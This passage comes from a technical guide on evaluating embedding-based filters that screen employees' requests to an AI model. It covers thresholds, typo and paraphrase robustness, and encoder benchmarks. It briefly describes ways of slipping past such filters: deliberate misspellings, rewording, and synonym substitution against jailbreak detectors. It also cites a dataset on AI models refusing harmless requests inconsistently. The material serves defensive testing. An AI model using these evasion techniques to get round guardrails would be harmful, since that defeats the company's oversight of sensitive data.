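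7. **Run the filter on live traffic without blocking anything.** API7 recommends looking at the scores of all requests, not just the ones the filter would have blocked. If the threshold is slightly too high, there will be no such requests, and the filter will look as if it never ran. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) cautions that the share of traffic a filter blocks is not its false positive rate, because some of the blocked requests may really be prohibited. People still have to label a sample. It should include requests just below the threshold, where the filter is most likely to have missed something.

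8. **Repeat the process after any change to the encoder or definitions.** This includes adding entries to an example list. In English on Alanova and colleagues' first benchmark, the false positive rate was 63% with a quarter of the reference list and 80% with all of it. Even without such changes, the requests that staff send will change over time, and 0DIN suggests checking the threshold about once a quarter.

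AUC doesn't show whether a threshold still works after the model changes. Shire and Kim studied detectors that read a language model's internal activity. They replaced the language model with an updated version and kept each detector and its threshold the same. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although none of the AUCs they compared changed by more than 0.0058, because the update had shifted the scores without much changing their order. They brought the false positive rate back to its target by rescoring stored harmless prompts and resetting the threshold, with no new labels. A company that keeps its test requests can do the same after changing its encoder, but it also has to rescore the prohibited requests to find out whether recall has changed.

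### One threshold or several

WSO2's Semantic Prompt Guard applies one threshold to every phrase on its deny list. In API7, each guardrail has its own threshold, so an administrator can set a different threshold for each category by creating one guardrail per category.

Separate thresholds for each definition are useful because permitted requests score higher against some definitions than others. Suppose 0.2% of permitted requests score above 0.70 against the definition about emailing a customer list to an outside firm, and 0.2% score above 0.55 against the definition about taking contact details to a new job. With a single threshold of 0.70, the second definition would miss every prohibited request that scores between 0.55 and 0.70, even though few permitted requests score that high against it. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 for both would make the first definition produce far too many false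 alarms.

The false alarms from separate definitions add up. Five definitions with a false positive rate of 0.2% each could together flag as many as 1% of permitted requests. To keep the total at 0.2%, the company has to divide that allowance among the five definitions. It could give a larger share to the definition that covers its most serious risk.

The team can score the same permitted requests against every definition and use those scores to set a separate threshold for each, even for a category with no known prohibited requests. It needs prohibited requests only to measure recall, which it should do for each definition even if they all share one threshold. At a target false positive rate of 5%, one of Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors caught an average of 74% of attacks across 12 types, but only 0.2% of one type.

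If a definition has poor recall even at the highest false positive rate the company can accept, adjusting the threshold won't help. The administrator has to rewrite the definition, add real examples or use a second check to filter out incorrect flags.

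## Testing with typos and misspellings

People who write test requests usually spell them correctly, but staff in a hurry often make typos. Even a company that chose its encoder, definitions and threshold carefully may therefore not know whether its filter catches "draft an emial to our resller with the full cleint list". WitnessAI claims in its patent application that its method finds a match despite typographical errors, but gives no measurements.

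### How a typo changes the tokens

An encoder reads text as tokens, so a typo affects it by changing how the text is split. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) compares how different tokenizers, the programs that do the splitting, handle "doctor" and the misspelling "doctro".

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT (a multilingual BERT) | doctor | doc + tro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
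| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| ByT5 (one token per byte) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

mBERT's starting vector for "doctor" reflects how the word was used throughout the training data. If the word is misspelled as "doctro", mBERT starts instead from the vectors for "doc", which often means a document, and "tro", which means very little. Attention can partly recover the intended meaning if the request also mentions a hospital or a prescription.

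Without that context, a misspelling greatly changes a single word's embedding. Benamar and colleagues (2022) tested two French versions of BERT on real misspellings, as described in Sperduti and Moreo's (2025) survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*. The average cosine similarity between a misspelled word and its correct form was 0.39 for medical texts, 0.27 for emails and 0.19 for legal texts.

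Some typos do much less harm because they leave the word's original tokens intact. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) gives the example of "robustnessd", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "robust", "ness" and "d". A very common typo like "teh" may have its own token if the tokenizer's training data came from the web. But a typo can also produce a different real word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models stopped answering correctly, even though both words have their own tokens.

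### Which words, how long a request, which tokenizer

A typo does more harm in a word that reveals a request's intent than in a word like "the". For example, a typo in "reseller" may remove the only sign that customer records are leaving the company. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders* measured this effect with search queries. A BERT-based encoder found 39.0% of the relevant passages in its top 50 results when the typos fell on any word other than function words, and 34.2% when they fell on the words that did most to identify the right passage.

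Misspellings probably make a request's intent harder to identify than a text's topic. Sperduti and Moreo report that Agarwal and colleagues (2007) misspelled up to 40% of the words in news articles and newsgroup posts, and classifiers based on word counts still sorted the texts by topic almost as well as before. A long article has dozens of words that indicate its topic, but a one-line request may have only one or two that indicate its intent.

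Embedding similarity seems fairly robust to small changes in names. Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, compared queries naming an author with documents by that author and by others. Changing one or two letters in the right author's name lowered the cosine only 24% to 36% as much as replacing it with a different author's name. This helps catch misspelled client names, but it also means that the encoder barely distinguishes two clients whose names differ by a letter.

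Length matters because one typo damages a larger share of a short request. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, fitted a curve to the scores of nine sentence encoders as they corrupted more and more of the text. The measure was how well cosines agreed with human ratings of sentence similarity. If ε is the share of characters replaced at random, the share of the original score that remains is roughly

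e^(−kε)

with k between 5.7 and 8.7, depending on the encoder. One wrong character in a request of 60 characters would cost 9% to 14% of the score, and one in 300 characters would cost 2% to 3%. These are rough figures, because the curve describes agreement with human ratings over many sentence pairs, not the cosine of a single request.

k varies partly because the encoders use different tokenizers. Among encoders with the same tokenizer, the rate at which scores fell varied only about half as much. Tao and colleagues also found that replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. But for the same number of changed tokens, deleting words moved the embedding about three times as far as replacing characters did, so a misspelled word usually keeps some of its meaning.

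For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, which isolates the tokenizer's effect better than any comparison of existing encoders. But these are language models with about a billion parameters, tested on multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to encoders. On English questions with typos, missing characters, scanning errors and similar noise, the models lost 15% of their accuracy on average. The loss ranged from 10% with TokenMonster, which has a small English-only vocabulary, to 19% with Aya, a multilingual tokenizer with a vocabulary eight times as large. In the other four languages, the average loss was 21%. The benchmark has only 40 basic general-knowledge questions per language, so a gap of two or three points between tokenizers means little.

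Larger models also lost less on noisy English. With the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the loss was 20% at 300 million parameters, 15% at 1 billion and 9% at 7 billion. This is a reason to include a larger encoder in a typo test, even though larger encoders gained little on BTZSC's clean text.

### How much similarity encoders lose

Tao and colleagues report the most useful results for a filter. They tested nine encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and several BGE and E5 models. The encoders kept only 51% to 63% of their original scores when 10% of the characters were replaced, but 87% to 89% when 10% of the words were deleted.

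A 10% character error rate is far higher than most people's. It damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), so the figures apply more to badly garbled messages than to hastily typed ones. Random character errors may also lower accuracy more than real typos do. According to Sperduti and Moreo's survey, Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that artificial errors hurt question-answering models slightly more on average than real ones.

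In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) tested whether newer commercial encoders rate text with superficial changes as closer to the original than text with changed meaning. They made three kinds of superficially damaged copies of long documents (biomedical papers, news articles and US bills), using random capital letters, deleting every tenth character, or replacing the letters e, i, a and o with digits. They also made copies with the sentences or words shuffled. A good similarity measure should rate the damaged copies closest to the original, the document's summary next and the shuffled copies last.

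| Similarity measure | Robustness score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Levenshtein ratio (counts character edits) | 0.333 |
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 0.319 |
| BM25 (matches words) | 0.283 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.243 |
| Voyage-3-large | 0.229 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.070 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.011 |

Much of the failure behind these very low scores probably has little to do with typos. The paper's main text defines the score as the share of documents for which the entire order is correct, but its appendix averages the success rates of three comparisons: damaged copies against the summary, damaged against shuffled, and the summary against shuffled. Many results for individual collections are close to a third, such as 0.327 and 0.333 for Gemini, which fits the appendix's definition if an encoder nearly always passes one comparison and fails the other two. Shuffled copies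 contain the same words as the original, so encoders probably rate them as almost identical to it and fail both comparisons that involve them, which is not a serious fault in a filter.

The gap between encoders is more informative. If the score is an average of three success rates, 0.011 means that text-embedding-3-small passed each comparison for at most 3.3% of documents. In that case, for nearly every document, at least one kind of superficial damage moved the embedding further than replacing the whole text with its summary did. Replacing four of the most common letters with digits damages text much more than ordinary typos do, but a company using this encoder, which appears in WSO2's sample configuration, has good reason to test it.

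### Conversational filler is a separate problem

Requests to an AI model often include greetings, apologies and remarks about the user's day. This filler dilutes the request, as any unrelated text does, so it can lower the similarity score even when every word is spelled correctly. Dallaire measured the cosine similarity between a reference text and questions containing different amounts of filler.

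| Filler | English, larger encoder | English, smaller encoder | French, larger encoder | French, smaller encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.828 | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.936 |
| Moderate | 0.749 | 0.806 | 0.653 | 0.757 |
| Heavy | 0.593 | 0.634 | 0.522 | 0.559 |

Heavy filler lowered the cosine by 28% to 40%. In the English example, the writer apologises for a random question, mentions being on a train and ends by asking whether the idea is a myth. The moderate version, "Hi! Quick question: according to science, can forests regulate the climate?", is closer to how many people write at work. Moderate filler lowered the cosine by about 10% in English and about 20% in French.

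Spelling correction doesn't remove filler. Dallaire recommends rewriting each query to keep only the core question, which adds a processing step to every request and often a language model call. Scoring each sentence separately, as with long texts, takes less computation. A typo test should leave filler out, and a second test should add filler to correctly spelled requests, so that the company can tell which problem lowered the scores.

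### When a lower score changes the decision

Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and typos lower every score by 0.06. These scores are invented.

| Request | Clean score | Score with typos | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prohibited | 0.84 | 0.78 | Still flagged |
| Reworded prohibited | 0.73 | 0.67 | Now missed |
| Vague prohibited | 0.62 | 0.56 | Missed both times |
| Related permitted | 0.72 | 0.66 | No longer a false alarm |
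| Unrelated permitted | 0.31 | 0.25 | Still allowed |

The drop is the same in every row, but it changes only two decisions, one of them for the better. How far recall falls depends on how many prohibited requests score just above the threshold. If 20% of prohibited requests have clean scores from 0.70 up to 0.76, recall falls by 20 percentage points. If only 2% do, it falls by 2 points. An average drop in cosine is therefore of little use for judging a filter unless it is compared with the filter's own scores.

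Many filters probably do have a lot of requests near the threshold, since prohibited and permitted scores overlapped with every encoder that API7 tested.

### A test procedure

1. Take at least 200 prohibited requests and 200 related permitted ones from the set kept aside for measuring results. Score the correctly spelled versions first.

2. Make copies with typos in one, two and three words. Use errors that people really make, such as swapped letters, neighbouring keys and missing or doubled letters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that language models respond differently to human-like typos and simple random ones.

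3. Make one set of copies with the typos in randomly chosen words and another with the typos in the words that carry the meaning. The first set estimates the effect of ordinary carelessness. The second is closer to the worst case, and it also matters because, as Sperduti and Moreo point out, some people misspell words on purpose to get past spam and moderation filters.

4. Make several versions of each copy, since two typos in the same word can split it very differently. Keep the results grouped by request, because five versions of one request are not five independent tests.

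5. Record the score, the decision and the number of tokens before and after. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) uses a similar pair of measurements, the change in input length and the loss of accuracy. If scores fall most where the number of tokens rises most, the tokenizer is a likely cause.

6. Report the average drop, the largest drops and the share of decisions that change, for each definition and for short and long requests separately. If 10 of 200 decisions change, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

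7. Repeat everything on the permitted requests. Typos don't always lower a score. If the colleague who wants to count customer records by region types "conut", the filter loses the word that best separates this request from the definition, and the score may rise.

8. Check the result with natural errors. Ravichander and colleagues asked people to retype questions without correcting their mistakes, and a company can do the same with its test requests in an afternoon.

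Any guard model used as a second check has its own tokenizer and needs the same test.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest fix is to clean the text before encoding it. Tao and colleagues expect spelling correction to help embedding systems most, because encoders handle missing words well but damaged characters badly. A company can add spelling correction without changing the encoder.

The main risk of a spelling corrector is that it may treat an unfamiliar name or technical term as a mistake, changing "regex" to "reflex" or a client called Brix to "bricks". It may also miss "weak" typed for "week", since both are in the dictionary. An administrator can reduce wrong corrections by giving the corrector a list of client names, product names and technical terms to leave alone. The filter can also score both the original and the corrected text and keep the higher score, so that a bad correction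 can't lower a request's score. This requires a second embedding and causes a few more false alarms, so the team should then check the threshold again.

Unicode normalisation solves the narrower problem of characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes, such as full-width or decorative ones. In TokSuite, the model with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts many such characters to plain ones, lost 11% of its accuracy on text styled this way, while the other 13 models lost 51% to 61%. The conversion takes little computation, but it can damage technical text, for example by turning "m²" into "m2".

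A more resource-intensive option is to train the encoder on misspelled text. Tao and colleagues trained two BERT models identically, except that half of the matching pairs for one model consisted of a clean sentence and a misspelled copy. With 10% of characters replaced, the model trained on misspellings kept 59% of its score, compared with 52% for the other model, but it lost a little accuracy on clean text. The gain was larger in the 2022 study of search encoders. Training on queries with typos raised the share of relevant passages in the top 50 from 39.0% to 54.8%, or from 34.2% to 49.1% when the typos fell on the most important words.

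*Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2023) refined this kind of training by pulling a misspelled query towards its correct version and pushing it away from other queries. This method beat the competing methods in every test with misspelled queries. Pushing different queries apart matters for names and technical terms, because an encoder that learns only to ignore small spelling differences may also ignore the difference between products called X200 and X300. Sperduti and Moreo add that no training set can cover every misspelling, and that artificial errors tend to over-represent some kinds of misspelling.

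Character-level models avoid the splitting problem. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, a model that processes text one character at a time, with the same method as three ordinary encoders. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score, while the others kept 49% to 55%. But in TokSuite's tests, ByT5 lost 17% of its accuracy on English typos, slightly more than the 15% average for all 14 models. Character-level models also process much longer sequences, since "doctor" becomes six tokens instead of one.

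Representing words by their spelling can also give different words similar vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) kept an ordinary tokenizer but built each token's starting vector from its bytes. In a small language model, the most likely next token stayed the same after a typo in 55.5% of 110 test pairs, compared with 47.3% for the ordinary design. But pairs like "nation" and "notion" also started out close together, so the later layers had to distinguish them. The same would be true of similar client names and product codes.

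Most companies should therefore start with normalisation and a spelling corrector that has a good list of protected words, then rerun the typo test. Replacing the encoder makes sense only if typos still change many decisions, because a new encoder would need all the earlier tests as well.

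## Testing with paraphrases and rewritten requests

A spelling corrector can undo a typo, but it doesn't help when an employee words a request differently. Paraphrasing can range from swapping one word to rewriting the whole request, and a filter may work on the first kind while missing most of the second. WitnessAI's claim that its method works despite paraphrasing means little unless we know how much of the wording changed.

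### Three degrees of rewording

The request from the opening example could change by different amounts:

| Degree of rewording | Request |
|---|---|
| None | Draft an email to our reseller with the full client list and everyone's phone numbers |
| Synonyms in the same sentence | Write an email to our distributor with the complete customer list and everyone's phone numbers |
| A new sentence with the same content | Our reseller wants the name and phone number of every client, so put them all in an email to her |
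| The same goal in unrelated words | Type up who buys from us and how to ring them, so that Priya's firm can have it |

The last version shares almost no words with the original, but it still states what the writer wants. Requests that don't state their purpose are a separate problem.

Paraphrase collections also distinguish small wording changes from more substantial rewriting. The *Annotation Guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (2021) tell annotators not to collect many pairs with only "elementary variation", such as a different word order or a single synonym. *A German Corpus for Text Similarity Detection Tasks* (2017) contains several versions of each source text, ranked from simple synonym replacement to more complex rewriting.

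### API7's measurement

On 1 September 2026, API7 measured recall separately for several kinds of rewording. It tested five encoders, two from OpenAI and one each from Google, Alibaba and the Beijing research institute BAAI. The filter had policies on weapons, illegal drugs, jailbreaks, disclosure of personal data and mentions of competitors. Each policy had a deny list of four English and four Chinese examples.

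API7 used 250 test requests, or probes, half in English and half in Chinese. In each language, 75 were prohibited, 25 were permitted but related, and 15 were permitted and unrelated. The other ten were copies of list entries, used as controls to confirm that an exact match scores about 1.

The English probes scored as follows against the English lists. The last column gives the share of prohibited probes that scored no higher than the highest-scoring related permitted probe.

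| Encoder | Highest unrelated score | Highest related permitted score | Median prohibited score | Prohibited probes at or below the highest related one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 44% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 56% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 49% |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 57% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 12% |

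With four of the encoders, a threshold high enough to let every related permitted request through would miss about half of the prohibited ones.

API7 then set each encoder's threshold to the lowest value, in steps of 0.01, at which it refused at most 5% of the 40 permitted probes. The next table shows these thresholds and each encoder's recall on 15 probes of each kind of prohibited request. "Divergent" requests have the same goal but use unrelated words.

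| | text-embedding-3-large | text-embedding-3-small | qwen3-embedding-8b | bge-m3 | gemini-embedding-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Near paraphrase | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same-intent rewrite | 67% | 53% | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Role-play | 40% | 27% | 40% | 40% | 87% |
| Indirect | 67% | 33% | 60% | 27% | 93% |
| Divergent | 40% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 73% |

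A test made up only of near paraphrases would have given every encoder a perfect score. Rewriting the sentence reduced recall to between 53% and 93%. When the wording diverged, four encoders caught 13% to 40% of the probes, and Google's caught 73%.

An average over all five kinds would hide this. Recall over all 75 prohibited probes ranged from 47% with text-embedding-3-small to 89% with Google's encoder, but these figures depend on API7's choice to include equal numbers of each kind. The same filters would have much higher recall if more of the probes were near paraphrases.

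The encoder in WSO2's sample configuration, text-embedding-3-small, caught only 3 of the 15 divergent probes, and WSO2's higher default threshold could not have caught more. This result only weakly supports WSO2's claim to handle "completely different words".

API7 also scored the Chinese probes against the English lists. The median prohibited score fell by about 0.1 with both OpenAI encoders and with Alibaba's, and changed by no more than 0.03 with the other two. With text-embedding-3-large, the median fell to 0.378, below the threshold of 0.43, so the filter would have missed more than half of the prohibited requests. Using Chinese lists brought the medians back to about their English level or higher.

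### How far to trust these results

Fifteen probes per cell is a small number. For a filter that catches k of n probes, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true recall:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If the filter catches 8 of 15 probes, p is 0.533 and the formula gives 0.526 ± 0.225, or about 30% to 75%. If it catches all 15, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 15/18.84, or about 80%.

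| Probes caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
| 6 of 15 | 40% | 20–64% |
| 3 of 15 | 20% | 7–45% |
| 2 of 15 | 13% | 4–38% |

Perfect results on 15 near paraphrases are compatible with a filter that misses one in five. Raising the lower limit on the catch rate to 95% would take 73 different requests, all caught. Pooling the five encoders' results doesn't meet that requirement, because all five were tested on the same 15 requests.

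For the four weaker encoders, the fall in recall from near paraphrases to divergent wording is too large to be chance. For Google's encoder, the fall from 15 probes caught to 11 could be chance. That encoder's overall lead is much less likely to be chance, since it caught 67 of the 75 prohibited probes and the next best caught 47. It also had the highest recall for every kind of request except near paraphrases, where all five encoders tied.

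API7 chose each threshold using the same permitted probes on which it reports the false positive rate, so the rate on new requests could easily be above 5%. The 5% is also an average over two very different groups of permitted requests, 25 related and 15 unrelated. With every encoder, the threshold was above the scores of all the unrelated requests but below the highest related score, so each filter must have refused one or two of the related requests (4% or 8%) and none of the unrelated ones. Zero false alarms among 15 requests is compatible with a true rate as high as 20%, so the test provides very little evidence about ordinary traffic.

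API7 was also testing its own feature with its own probes. That is not a strong reason to doubt the results, since they are unflattering and API7 advises against relying on semantic screening alone for an important policy. Its release post, *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026), adds that a similarity score is not the probability that a request is malicious. But people who know how a filter works may write probes that differ from users' requests, and other choices could have changed any of these figures.

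Finally, the lists contained example requests, not definitions. A user might type a near paraphrase of "Email this client list to our reseller", but users rarely type anything close to "The user wants to send customer records to someone outside the company". The 100% row therefore has no real equivalent for a filter that uses only definitions. Such a filter might handle divergent wording better than an example list does, because a definition names the goal directly, but API7 didn't test this.

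### When shared words and shared meaning conflict

Independent studies have tested encoders on sets of three texts: an original, a rewording with the same meaning, and a text with a different meaning that keeps most of the original's words. A good encoder should place the rewording closer to the original.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, built 875 triplets from opinions on public questions. Each triplet contains an original opinion and two rewrites by GPT-4o, one that keeps the stance but changes the wording and one that reverses the stance in nearly the same words. One original begins "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics". The reversed version, with "illegal" and "a place", had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, higher than the 0.82 for the reworded version that kept the same view.

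The table shows the percentage of triplets that each encoder ranked correctly; guessing would score 50%. For the "natural" column, participants rated real statements, and the encoder had to place each participant's own opinion closer to the statement they preferred.

| Encoder | Natural | Constructed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
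| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |

Blair and colleagues explain the failure by splitting each embedding into a part that carries the stance and a part that carries everything else, such as topic, style and choice of words. If a is the original, p the rewording and n the opposite view, then

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

where Δ_S is the rewording's advantage in stance and Δ_T is its advantage in everything else. Cosine similarity simply adds the two. When people who agree also use similar words, both terms are positive and the encoder seems to understand opinions. In the constructed triplets, Δ_T is negative and usually larger than Δ_S.

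A filter can have the same problem with purpose instead of stance. In an invented example, a reworded prohibited request gets 0.40 of its score from sharing the definition's purpose and 0.10 from its wording, while a related permitted request gets 0.10 from purpose and 0.45 from wording. The permitted request wrongly scores higher, 0.55 to 0.50, even though the encoder registers the purpose.

Labelled data can correct the weighting without retraining the encoder. Blair and colleagues used participants' votes on a topic to learn which directions in the frozen embeddings carry the stance, and discarded the rest. In the example about religion and politics, the rewording's score rose to 0.99 and the opposite view's score fell to −0.74. A company would need labelled requests for each policy to do the same, so the filter would no longer be zero-shot.

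Opposite opinions often differ by a negation, which encoders handle poorly. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) tested other changes in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, using 4,757 sets of three image captions, two with the same meaning and one with a different meaning. An encoder passed only if the two captions with the same meaning were closer to each other than either was to the third, so guessing would score about 33%. The table compares people's scores with those of nine encoders, including MiniLM, BGE and E5 models.

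| Change in meaning | Example | People | Encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | clocks on the wall → on the ceiling | 97% | 91–97% |
| Replace an attribute | open pizza boxes → closed ones | 98% | 74–87% |
| Replace a relation | a motorcycle inside a building → outside it | 97% | 70–81% |
| Swap two attributes | brown water from a hydrant → water from a brown hydrant | 93% | 24–49% |
| Swap two objects | holding a spoon, looking at a cupcake → the reverse | 97% | 16–47% |

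Swapped roles matter most for a filter on customer records. "Email our client list to the reseller" and "ask the reseller to email us its client list" use nearly the same words, but only the first would send the company's records outside. An encoder that doesn't distinguish sender from recipient will probably give both a high score.

Newer and larger encoders still have this weakness. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, repeated the caption test with embedding models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. The models performed best when the main object changed and poorly when only an attribute or relation did. They were almost perfect on a second set, in which the misleading text names a different person or place. A test that varies only the names in a request would therefore overstate an encoder's accuracy.

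In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) found negation easier for encoders than swapped roles or antonyms. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence that encoders handle "not" badly, but the difference is probably due to the task. Their encoders compared a translated sentence with the English original and with an altered copy of that original. The two English sentences were almost identical, so noticing the "not" was enough. When the right answer is a paraphrase, the encoder has to give the "not" more weight than all the differences in wording. Accuracy was about 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

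All these tests set up conflicts that are less common in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues' low negation scores, 19% to 24%, came from comparing a request with its own negated copy. When they started from a different request for the same thing, so that neither option was a copy of it, the encoders chose correctly 84% to 88% of the time. The second test is closer to matching requests against a definition, because permitted requests rarely copy the definition's wording.

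A permitted request may contain a denied example word for word, though. API7's release post describes a customer who reports a suspected attack and quotes the malicious instruction. The company wants to answer such a message.

### Why many paraphrase tests are too easy

A company could save work by using a published set of paraphrases, but many of these sets are too biased for testing an embedding filter because their creators used embedding similarity to decide which paraphrases to keep.

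ParaGuard is a set of about 10,000 prompts for testing whether language models refuse harmless requests inconsistently. To build it, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, 2025) generated five variants of each of 2,000 prompts. They kept a variant only if its MiniLM embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's. They also dropped variants spelled almost identically to the original and any whose estimated risk fell outside a middle range.

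The cosine rule is a reasonable way to remove variants that change the subject, but it also removes faithful rewordings that MiniLM scores as dissimilar to the original. A filter that used MiniLM, with the original prompts as examples and a threshold of 0.60, would catch every variant in ParaGuard because the rule had already removed any it would miss. A different encoder would miss some variants, but encoders trained on similar data probably give low scores to many of the same rewordings, so the test would still be too easy.

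*Say It Another Way* (2025) uses a higher cut-off, accepting paraphrases only above a similarity of 0.75, and *SPARTA* (2025) uses 0.825 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Both papers chose their cut-offs by comparison with human labels. This finds the best compromise that a single cut-off allows, but it doesn't remove the bias. Even at 0.825, SPARTA's precision was 0.671, so about a third of the pairs it accepted were not true paraphrases. A similarity cut-off can also discard good rewordings and keep sentences that share many words but differ in meaning.

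*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing human ratings of how well rewritten texts preserved the original meaning with how far each rewrite moved the embedding. If cosine similarity were a good test of faithfulness, the worst rewrites would have moved the embedding furthest. For most kinds of rewriting, the rank correlation between quality and movement was only about −0.2, where −1 would be perfect agreement. For texts that a language model had expanded and then summarised, it was +0.03, which is almost no relation.

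These correlations would be stronger if the sample had included more bad rewrites. The average rating was 4.09 out of 5, so quality varied little. A cosine rule can still remove nonsense, but it is a poor way to choose among rewrites that all look reasonable.

A test set can avoid the bias by checking meaning with something other than embeddings. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) had the language model Gemma 3 write paraphrases and rate how well they preserved the meaning. In case Gemma overrated its own paraphrases, three other language models rated them too, and each model's average rating was above 4.2 out of 5. The paraphrases also differed greatly from the originals in form, with about 0.8 word edits per word of text.

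On these paraphrases, agreement between five encoders' similarity scores and human ratings fell by 1.7 to 5.1 points out of 100, and by 3.9 on average. The drop wasn't smaller for larger encoders. It was 4.2 points for Qwen's 0.6-billion-parameter encoder and 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

The 4-point loss is small beside API7's results, but Frank and Afli measured only whether encoders still ranked pairs of sentences in the right order. If every score fell by the same amount, that order would not change, but a filter with a fixed threshold could lose much of its recall.

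### Building a graded test set

A company can build a test set that measures recall separately for each degree of rewording:

1. **Choose the starting requests.** The team takes at least 20 plainly worded prohibited requests per definition from the set it kept aside for measuring results. With five definitions, that gives 100 requests for each degree. If the filter catches half of the 100, the 95% interval is 40% to 60%. For a single definition with 20 requests, it is 30% to 70%, so the most serious risks deserve more.

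2. **Write the first two degrees from those requests.** One version replaces some words with synonyms and keeps the sentence structure. Another expresses the same content in a new sentence. A language model can draft both.

3. **Write the third degree from the goal alone.** Anyone who sees the original request will tend to reuse its words. The team should instead describe a situation, such as "Priya works at a reseller and you want her to have our customers' details", and ask several colleagues what they would type. They shouldn't see the definition or any example. The situation will also suggest some words, so different colleagues should get different descriptions of it. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) used a similar idea, collecting sentences that imply each other but differ as much as possible in wording.

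4. **Measure how much the wording changed.** For each version, the team records the share of its content words that also appear in the original, the definition or any listed example. This check can move a request to a different degree, but it shouldn't decide whether the meaning is the same.

5. **Check the meaning without using embeddings.** For the first two degrees, an entailment model can check whether each version follows from the other. Michail and colleagues used a two-way check of this kind, though for the opposite purpose of confirming that an edit had changed the meaning. In their own inspection of 200 pairs per dataset, at least 99% were valid. If a language model does the checking, it shouldn't be the one that wrote the paraphrases, as it was in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of guard models.

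6. **Have people check every third-degree request.** Two requests can serve the same goal without either implying the other, so an entailment model would reject many good ones. Three reviewers should each answer whether the writer is trying to do what the definition prohibits, and the majority decides. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed on a similar question for 79% of requests. The team should keep a record of split votes, since they may mean that the policy itself is unclear.

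7. **Add permitted requests that look similar.** *PatchBench* (2026), a test of repairs to language models' safety behaviour, offers a useful design. Each harmful prompt comes with 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five that reuse its alarming words in a harmless context. For a filter, the team should also include requests with the roles reversed, such as asking the reseller for its client list, and messages that quote a prohibited request in order to report it.

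8. **Run the filter at its existing threshold.** The team reports recall for each degree and definition with its interval, next to the false positive rate on the similar permitted requests.

9. **Write new requests after every fix.** If the team adds the missed requests to the filter as examples, it will catch those and close copies of them, so rerunning the same test will show a large improvement. A fresh batch from other colleagues will show whether the filter has become any better at wording it hasn't seen. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on synonyms for this batch: up to 20 rounds of synonym replacement took only 16.1% of jailbreak prompts below a similarity threshold.

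## Testing with requests that do not state their purpose

Suppose an employee tells the company's AI assistant, "Priya starts at our reseller on Monday and she has no idea who our clients are or how to reach them". Literally, this only describes Priya's situation, but most readers would take it as a request for the client list, because people seldom tell an assistant such things for no reason.

Every reworded request in the previous section still stated what the writer wanted. The requests in this section literally mean something else, and the reader has to infer their purpose from background knowledge. An encoder could accurately represent a sentence as being about a new employee at another firm and still place it far from the definition "The user wants to send customer records to someone outside the company". WitnessAI's patent claims cover this kind of implicit language. API7's indirect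 probes test it only on a small scale, and its five encoders caught between 27% and 93% of them.

### Implicature and presupposition

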